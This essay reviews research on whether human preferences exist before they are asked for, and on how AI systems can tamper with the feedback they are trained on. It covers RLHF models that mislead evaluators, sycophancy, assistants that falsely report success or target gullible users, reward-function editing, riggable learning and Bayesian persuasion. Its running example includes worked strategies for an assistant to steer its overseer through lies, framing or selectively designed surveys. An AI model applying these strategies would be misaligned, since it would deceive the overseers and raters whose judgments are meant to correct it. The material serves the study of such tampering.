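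The word "never" makes the relation fragile when people's answers are noisy. If the overseer chooses relining over repair 95% of the time under every frame, and a developer asks 20 times, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the overseer chooses repair at least once, and the relation would then no longer rank relining above repair. A developer could ignore options that someone chooses less than, say, 10% of the time under each frame, but that threshold would be arbitrary, and Bernheim and Rangel's proof that the ranking has no cycles would no longer apply.

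### Who decides which frames count

Admitting more frames can only remove comparisons from P*, and excluding frames can only add them. If the developer excludes the road-first description, five of the six comparisons survive, all but the one between relining and replacement. If the developer instead admits a fourth frame, in which the assistant falsely says that the lining would poison the water and the overseer ranks repair first, then patch, replace and reline, only the preference for repair over a patch survives. Whoever chooses the frames therefore largely decides how much of a baseline there is.

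Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". This is circular for anyone who wants to use P* to define manipulation, though it may be reasonable advice for an economist. Their more specific rule excludes a situation if the person misunderstands what they are choosing between. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence of misunderstanding from psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of what the person knows. Their rule excludes the lies about corrosion and poisoned water, but it doesn't exclude either order of presentation, because the overseer understands the plans both ways.

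The overseer could decide which presentation to trust, much as Kahneman proposed. Bernheim and Rangel reply that a choice between presentations is itself a choice with its own frame. Suppose someone decides on Monday to have fruit on Friday, then on Friday wants cake. If they choose on Monday which decision should count, they are again choosing at a distance from the cake, and whether to trust choices made at that distance is the point in dispute. A further choice about how to settle the matter would raise the same problem, as would every choice after it.

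In practice, they recommend marking doubtful situations as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change when these are left out. A developer could do the same with the ways of presenting an answer to raters. The assistant should not choose which presentations to leave out, since it could keep only those that favour the jobs it does well. A developer that profits from short jobs has a similar conflict of interest.

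### Values and roles in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues look for stability in the values from which people build preferences. They regard preference as a thin concept, because it records only that one option is better and leaves out why. Concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and health say more, since they describe an option as well as judging it. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

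1. The person evaluates the options separately under each relevant value.
2. The person weighs the values against each other as far as possible, which may leave some options unranked.
3. The person decides on the basis of the resulting ranking, gaps included.

Their example of a gap is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may care deeply about both political freedom and material security without having a rate of exchange between them.

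This model separates two kinds of influence on the overseer. The lie about corrosion corrupts the overseer's evaluation of the repair plan, which an accurate survey could correct. The order of information on the page affects how the overseer weighs the road against the life of the pipe, but there may have been no earlier preference to corrupt.

But values are not a fixed foundation either. In the choice-blindness experiment on morality, people corrected reversals of their principles slightly less often than reversals of their opinions on topical issues. If stable principles underlay people's opinions, they should have corrected the reversed principles more often, although some may have found the abstract statements harder to remember.

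Tan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role rather than simply satisfy a user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For the assistant on the water main, they might include reporting surveys truthfully and describing the drawbacks of every plan. Such a standard would let us condemn the lie without a baseline, but people would still have to set it, and their answers about standards depend partly on how someone asks.

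Doctors already face this problem. Slovic discusses an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1991) that a doctor who explains treatments to a patient also helps construct the patient's preference between them, and so can't claim to be only supplying information. MacLean concludes that doctors should shape preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple guidelines for doing so. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) similarly compare people who design environmental surveys to architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one.

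### What each position implies for step 2

The positions disagree about whether step 2 is true.

| Position | Answer to step 2 |
|---|---|
| Strong construction | True, and of every preference |
| Discovered preferences | False, because early answers misreport an order that already exists |
| Inherent preferences | False of dispositions, but it can be true of a ranking |
| Preference purification | False wherever error-free reasoning would settle the choice |
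| Unambiguous choice | Left open, because P* requires only that choices agree across frames |
| Values before preferences | True of many preferences, but not of the values behind them |

The evidence counts against both extremes, strong construction and a complete preference order that exists before elicitation. Step 2 is probably true of many trade-offs, including the one between a closed road and a longer-lasting pipe. But a baseline does not require a pre-existing preference. The overseer may never have thought about patches before the assistant mentioned one, and would still choose the repair under any frame that described both options honestly.

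## Studies of influence on raters and users by designers and by AI systems

If the way a question is asked can change the answer, whoever controls how it is asked can change the answer too. Developers have this control when they write questions for raters, and an AI system has part of it when it produces the text that people judge. Researchers have measured both kinds of influence, but what their measurements can establish depends on whether the question has a correct answer.

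### Designers who change their raters' answers

An RLHF algorithm has to assume a rule for how people turn what they value into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people follow the rule the algorithm already assumes, whereas most researchers look for a rule that describes people better.

Their raters compared short paths that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. A rater could judge a path by its "partial return", the points earned along it, or by its "regret", how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose two paths start eight moves from the destination and each takes three moves. Path A collects two coins and ends nine moves from the destination. Path B heads straight towards the destination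 and ends five moves away.

Points so far: A = −3 + 2 = −1, B = −3

Best possible final score: A = −1 − 9 + 50 = 40, B = −3 − 5 + 50 = 42

Partial return favours A, but regret favours B because B can still reach 42, the best score available from the start if there are no other coins nearby.

The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways. They displayed the relevant numbers beside the paths, trained people to apply the rule, or replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one that hinted at the rule. The new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule.

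| Intervention | People per group | Rule | Match without it | Match with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| New question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

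The new question didn't detectably move people towards regret, perhaps because they already leaned that way. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third rule moved people significantly towards regret instead, so designers can't always predict how their wording will affect people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. That is plausible in this game, because the researchers supplied the reward, taught everyone the point values and excluded people who failed a test on them. Someone who picks path A after the training has not come to care more about coins. But people who rate a chatbot's answers bring their own values, and nobody can check whether a new question has changed those values.

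The training also did more than help people express a preference. Raters practised with feedback on which choices were correct, and those in the partial-return group then judged which path had the highest score so far, which is closer to arithmetic. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), while the regret group averaged 6.3. Following the rule did not always help the algorithm, either. Reward functions learned from the partial-return group led to good play less often than those learned from untrained raters, which the researchers could discover only because the game has a known score.

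Suppose the developer of the water-main assistant changes the overseers' question from "Which plan do you prefer?" to "Which plan has better immediate outcomes?", and more of them choose repair. If the assistant secretly made the same change, the overseers would read the same words and give the same answers. So the effect on the answers can't be what makes the developer's change calibration and the assistant's change tampering.

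One difference is that a developer who wrote the question knows to treat the answers as judgments of immediate outcomes. If the assistant wrote it, the developer will go on treating the answers as judgments of the whole plan, and will train the assistant to favour short jobs. This fits Everitt and colleagues' view that tampering breaks the conditions under which feedback was supposed to be informative. However, a developer who rewords the question and forgets to tell the team that trains the model will do the same damage, and most people would call that a mistake rather than tampering.

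The other difference is how the wording came about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed several questions, ranked them by how well they expected each to convey the rule, and held a vote. An assistant trained on ratings would tend towards whichever wording raised its ratings, whether or not that wording conveyed anything.

AI systems already influence labels in ordinary annotation work, when a language model suggests a label and a person confirms or changes it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task and found that the suggestions anchored their labels. Specialists might be less affected. Nobody had trained the model to influence the crowdworkers. Because the task was ambiguous, there could be no answer key for judging whether the suggestions had made the labels better or worse.

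### Models trained on approval

When the correct answers are known, researchers can measure how training a model on human approval affects the people who give it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Careful readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions, and automatic tests determined whether each program worked.

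RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the output for questions and programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Accepted before RLHF | Accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A prediction of people's judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
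| Questions | A prediction of votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests, much as people check code | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they had not become lazier. Those models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

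If y is the correct verdict on an output, the harm in this experiment is

P(judgment ≠ y after RLHF) − P(judgment ≠ y before RLHF)

As with the false report about corrosion, the truth is the standard, and the evaluators' preferences don't enter into it.

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Like earlier researchers who studied recommender systems, they simulated the users, in this case with language models. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed without the user seeing the failure, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

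In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible. The assistant learned to encourage habits such as drug use in those users and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the difference. Because the researchers wrote the gullible users themselves, the result shows that training can produce this targeting if such users exist, but does not show how common they are. Averages can hide this kind of influence, since completely reversing the judgments of 2% of raters would move the average by at most two percentage points.

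These experiments show what approval training produces, but not whether the model acts on a belief about what its judge wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences.

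Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. With the late version, the copy that had read about a grader who rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The later versions also sided more with the grader over users and developers on a set of coding tests.

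The grader here was a program, so the experiment does not show o3 influencing a person. But a model that does whatever it expects its judge to reward would have a reason to influence a human judge if it could. The method also changes what the AI believes about its judge without changing the judge, so it does not need a baseline for what the judge would otherwise have preferred.

### With and without an answer key

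Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with users or flatter them, can lead people to a false conclusion even if everything the system tells them is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Of those who received random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the rate among people who talked to a GPT model with its usual settings. The paper attributes this difference to sycophantic assistants picking examples that fit the user's guess.

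Suppose the rule is "three even numbers in rising order", with numbers up to 20, and the user guesses "three consecutive even numbers". The rule allows 120 sequences and the guess only 8. If an assistant picks its examples from those 8, such as 4, 6, 8, they fit both the rule and the guess. A user who thinks the examples are random will give each one a 1 in 8 chance of appearing if the guess is right and a 1 in 120 chance if the broader rule is. Each example therefore multiplies the user's odds in favour of the guess by 15, and two multiply them by 225. The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the examples were chosen at random. An assistant that mentions only the true facts in favour of a short repair could mislead an overseer in the same way.

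Sycophantic AI doesn't always drive people's decisions further apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which ranged from forecasting the stock market to sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary AI to move people further apart. The more sycophantic AI reduced the convergence but didn't drive people further apart than deciding alone.

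The ordinary AI raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with a correct answer, so on average it seems to have informed people. Convergence was about as strong on the tasks that depend on people's own preferences, but its meaning there is unclear. For example, one person might plan to give a stranger nothing and another to give half the money, and after the chat both give a quarter. Each may have thought of something they had neglected, or both may have adopted the chatbot's idea of a reasonable share.

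A randomised experiment on such a question yields only a difference between two groups:

effect = average answer with the AI − average answer without it

Swapping which group counts as the baseline changes only the sign of the measured effect. Suppose 70 of 100 overseers choose replacement when the assistant begins with the life of the pipe, and 45 of another 100 do when it begins with the road. The order changed the result by 25 percentage points, but we can't tell from these numbers which group's page corrupted its judgment, or whether either did. A third group that read an engineer's report would not settle this, because the report would also have to present one consideration first.

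When an AI tries to change political opinions, researchers can at least check the facts it uses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which one of 19 language models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

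Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Instructing them to use facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructing them only to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The results don't support classing the false claims as manipulation and the true ones as information, with the opinion that the true claims alone would produce as the baseline. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and across all the experiments the number of claims mattered more than how many were false. People would probably have moved about as far after hearing only true claims chosen to support one side. We can say that a false statistic corrupted someone's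 belief about the statistic, but it is harder to say whether it also corrupted their opinion on the policy.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) deals with this by measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. A conversation can therefore be called manipulative even if it changed nobody's mind, but somebody has to decide beforehand which techniques count. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

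Public opinion can serve as an imperfect substitute for an answer key. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. Some participants read about a hypothetical dispute and one AI reply, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. The table shows the effect of a sycophantic AI relative to a non-sycophantic one, on scales from 1 to 7.

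| Measure | Hypothetical dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues regard the change in judgment as harmful. They have some grounds for this in the hypothetical disputes, which they took from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. But that vote is also a set of elicited judgments, from people who had heard only one side. The real conflicts had no such vote. The experiments also had no group without an AI, so part of the difference in judgment could come from the non-sycophantic AI lowering people's confidence in their own side.

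The higher ratings matter because developers may train on them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of a chatbot, each with different instructions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time on factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. They then had 200 people discuss subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

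This does not quite show that people penalize accuracy, because the accuracy scores come from the factual questions and the ratings from other conversations, in which people may have disliked the chatbot's manner. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate effects. Approval also doesn't keep rising with flattery. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable.

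### Approval of deployed assistants

OpenAI described how users' approval can mislead a developer in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

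Before the release, OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one on a small share of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a sound way to find out which version people preferred, but it could not show that something had gone wrong with their approval, because approval was what it measured. The company changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

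Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

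Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who ask for a verdict on a former partner may be easier to please than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, although the pattern held within each subject area. A reward model may also favor problematic replies less than users do. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited such problems, the share of problematic replies changed little.

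When a conversation contained signs that a distortion had actually occurred, the ratings differed by type of distortion. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Those who appeared to have acted against their own values, or to have made a judgment that wasn't their own, gave one much less often. The obvious explanation is that people mark an assistant down for a distortion only if they notice it, and someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has not noticed. Raters in the choice-blindness experiments who defend an answer they had rejected are in a similar position. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because the classifier often identified distorted actions and value judgments by the user's regret, and users who regret something are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

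The three kinds of distortion also need different standards. Sharma and colleagues define a distorted belief as an inaccurate one, so it can be checked against the facts. They define a distorted value judgment as one that is "inauthentic" to the person's values, which a transcript rarely reveals. In practice, they used a classifier to detect people handing a moral question over to the AI, and they accept that deferring to someone isn't always a mistake.

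A user's later regret seems to offer a baseline because the user supplies the standard, but the regret may depend on how things turned out. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and later told Claude "it wasn't me". These statements are better evidence than ratings given before the messages were sent. However, many of the messages had also led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the user, and the same user might have felt that the words were their own if the reply had been kind.

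## Formal models of tampering and the true reward they assume

Researchers who model tampering mathematically can include the correct feedback as a variable, so they don't need to infer it from an answer key or a user's regret. They can then prove when an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to raise its reward, has an incentive to tamper. The proofs apply to a constructed preference only if something about the overseer corresponds to the variable for correct feedback.

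### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can edit

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. The agent can use a variable to gain reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Because an arrow shows only a possible effect, a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove one exists.

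Their model contains two reward functions. The implemented one, Θₜ, is whatever produces the agent's reward at time t, such as a reward model fitted to ratings. The intended one, Θ\*, describes what the user wants. In state Sₜ, the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), although the user would like it to maximise R(Sₜ; Θ\*). The agent's actions can change the implemented function, so the diagram contains the path

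action → Θ₂ → reward

as well as the path the user wants, which runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward. No arrow leads from an action to Θ\*. This symbol is the model's uncorrupted baseline, and it has the same value whatever the agent does.

They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes one diamond and two rocks around. At each step it receives

reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

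The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The implemented function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead. The user, on one square, corrects both values if the agent goes there, but the agent can also flip the values itself on two other squares. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Intended reward |
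|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both numbers to +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary agent that maximises its reward will enter the squares that flip the numbers. By Everitt and colleagues' definition this is tampering, because one of the conditions the user relied on was that the agent would stay off those squares. The designer needs some idea of Θ\* to know which conditions to impose.

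One of their remedies is to have the agent maximise Θ\* directly and treat whatever the user says as evidence about it. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to influence the user's feedback except to make it more informative, and on the grid it goes straight to the user. But the agent never observes Θ\*, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to Θ\*, and the designer has to specify this. For the water main, the designer would have to state the probability that an overseer who truly prefers replacement chooses repair when the page begins with the road. If the overseer has never weighed the two plans, the designer has nothing to base this number on.

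Everitt and colleagues treat corrupting the information that goes into the reward function as a separate problem. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if taping pictures to a camera lens. The false report about corrosion is this kind of tampering. The order of facts on a page leaves the information intact, so it is more like a change to the reward function, where the only standard is Θ\*.

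### Feedback stored in blocks

In REALab, a simulated world that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering, an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks. A program called the feedback provider sets the distance, but the agent can change it by pushing the blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the reward until the program next sets the distance, and pushing the other corrupts it permanently.

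The mathematical version adds a query K, which the agent can put to the feedback provider at each step. The true feedback is D = δ(S, K), where S is the current state and δ is a rule that the agent's designer chooses. The agent receives

D̃ = c(S′, K, D)

where S′ is the next state and c is a "corruption function". If D̃ equals D, the feedback has arrived intact. A further function r, the true reward, measures how well the agent did the task, and the agent can't influence it. D is thus the baseline for a single message, while r is the baseline for the whole task.

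In the blocks example, the program calculates D before the agent pushes anything, but an overseer's preference may have no value before the query. Suppose the query is the page describing the two plans, and the overseer's answer depends on which fact comes first. If δ is the conclusion the overseer reaches after reading the page, the assistant receives δ exactly, and under the model the feedback is uncorrupted whichever page the assistant picks. To call either answer corrupted, the modeller has to use r instead, which means deciding how r ranks the plans. One way to do this is to appeal to the user's idealised preferences, as Kumar and colleagues do.

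More recent models also assume a true reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that developers who knew what an evaluator believed an AI had done could treat the feedback as a judgment of that behaviour instead of the actual behaviour. This would work well for the lie about corrosion, since the overseer who approved the repair gave a sensible verdict on repairing a sound pipe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent has an incentive to rewire its reward if the rewired reward is higher than every legitimate one, which requires a way to distinguish rewired rewards from legitimate ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward r\* expresses the designer's preferences. The agent treats r\* as a random variable because it doesn't know those preferences, but the model doesn't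 allow for a designer who has yet to form one.

### Learning that the learner can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer from the first parent they ask. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child wants as many points as possible, so it matters whether the choice of parent can affect the answer.

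Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a good learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected result. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, let π be the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

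Σ P(h | π) e(h), summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy, and remains so from any point the agent may reach.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if learning only reveals something that the environment has already settled. Writing μ for a possible environment, this requires

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

The agent's history can change how probable each environment μ is, but the link from an environment to a reward function R must not depend on what the agent does. P(R | μ) therefore has the same role as Θ\* in Everitt and colleagues' work. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the child's case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

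| What the child believes | Asking the mother | Asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% banker | 0% banker | Riggable |

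In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lost the child a point, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. But asking her would then be one point worse than asking the father under either reward function. In a simulated version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", and it asked neither of them and went for the banker's money.

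The overseer's choice between pages has the same structure. Suppose overseers prefer plan A, replacement, 70% of the time when the page begins with the life of the pipe (frame 1), and 40% of the time when it begins with the road (frame 2). Let R_A reward carrying out replacement and R_B reward carrying out repair. The assistant's expected reward function is then:

Frame 1: 0.7 R_A + 0.3 R_B

Frame 2: 0.4 R_A + 0.6 R_B

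These differ, so an assistant that picks the frame has a riggable learning process. Suppose it can earn 6 points for a replacement if the overseer wants a replacement, and 10 for a repair if the overseer wants a repair. Its expected score is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 under frame 1 and 8.4 under frame 2. An assistant that maximises its expected score will choose frame 2 and begin with the road.

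We can work this out without knowing which plan the overseer really prefers, which is a considerable advantage over a definition that relies on Θ\*. But unriggability doesn't identify the right answer either. If a developer took the choice of page away from the assistant and always used frame 1, or always used frame 2, the process would be unriggable in both cases. Yet the assistant would learn to expect the overseer to prefer replacement 70% of the time with frame 1 and 40% of the time with frame 2. *Reward function learning*, a blog post that develops the same theory, gives more extreme examples. A household robot's learning process is uninfluenceable if it asks an adult what to do, but also if it asks an infant who answers at random, or asks the adult and does the opposite.

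An agent can also abuse an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a game of chess in which a coin toss decides the agent's colour, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for white and black. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that a win for white is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, another post about this theory, points out that an agent whose reward is always the amount people smile can't rig what it learns but still has a reason to drug them.

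Unriggability may also depend on what the agent doesn't know. According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, processes that are unriggable but influenceable generally stop being unriggable when the agent gains more information. Suppose half of all overseers choose replacement under frame 1 and repair under frame 2, while the other half do the reverse. An assistant that can't tell them apart expects a 50% preference for replacement under either frame. If it remembers from earlier jobs which kind of overseer it has, it can get either answer by choosing the frame. An experiment that compared only the average preference under each frame would find no framing effect.

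### Looking at a coin and setting it

The idea behind unriggability comes from probability theory. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a tossed and covered coin whose upward side will determine the agent's reward function. If the agent looks, it learns about the coin, and its probability of heads goes from 50% to either 0% or 100% with equal chance, so the average is still 50%. If it turns the coin to heads, the probability goes to 100% for certain, but the agent hasn't learned about the coin.

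In general, for a hypothesis H and possible pieces of evidence E,

P(H) = Σ P(H | E) P(E), summed over all the evidence that might turn up

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 40% chance that the pipe is corroded and orders a survey that is right 90% of the time. The survey will report corrosion with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, which raises the overseer's belief to 86%. If it reports no corrosion, the belief falls to 7%. The average belief after the survey is 0.42 × 86% + 0.58 × 7%, which is 40% apart from rounding. If the overseer expected the survey to raise this belief on average, they would already have a reason to raise it.

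An assistant can predict how framing will shift the average. If it knows the figures of 70% and 40%, it can expect 30 percentage points more support for replacement by choosing frame 1. Even if overseers had some average inclination towards replacement before reading either page, it couldn't equal both figures, so at least one of the pages would shift it predictably.

The reflection principle requires a person's present belief to equal the average of their possible later beliefs. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a change from one set of probabilities to several possible later ones can be represented as learning some proposition if and only if the first set is a weighted average of the later ones. Forgetting, misinformation and manipulation can all violate the reflection principle. Huttegger treats the principle as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning, because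 the propositions in the proof may be mathematical artefacts that correspond to no real evidence.

The test also gives false positives when the agent already knows the evidence. In the version of the story where the supplier no longer makes a part that the repair needs, suppose overseers choose replacement 30% of the time if the assistant doesn't mention this and 90% if it does. The assistant can predict this 60-point shift, which is twice the effect of framing, so the learning process is riggable by the same definition, even though telling overseers about the part clearly informs them.

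This calculation uses the assistant's probabilities, but the reflection principle applies to the beliefs of the person who is learning. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the part is unavailable and trusts the assistant to report either way. The overseer then expects to become certain that it is unavailable with probability 0.2 and certain that it is available with probability 0.8. The average is 20%, which matches the overseer's current belief, so this case passes the test. A test for tampering would therefore have to cover every report the assistant might have made and how the overseer would have responded to each, not just the one report it made.

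### An honest prosecutor

Even this version of the test allows a lot of steering. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

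With no investigation, the judge never convicts. With one that reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7:

P(incriminating result) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. Her average estimate of the probability of guilt after the investigation is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before, so the prosecutor passes the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any set of later beliefs with the right average is possible, so the rule constrains only the average.

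The judge learns something from the investigation, since every defendant she acquits is certainly innocent, but her verdicts are no more accurate than if she acquitted everyone. Acquitting everyone would make her right 70% of the time. After the investigation she correctly convicts 30% of all defendants and correctly acquits 40%, which also adds up to 70%.

An assistant that prefers short jobs could do the same with a survey. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the pipe is sound enough to repair, and will approve a repair if that probability reaches 50%. The assistant picks a survey method that always passes a sound pipe and passes a corroded one with probability 3/7. It reports every result truthfully, and the overseer approves a repair in 60% of cases, half of which involve corroded pipes.

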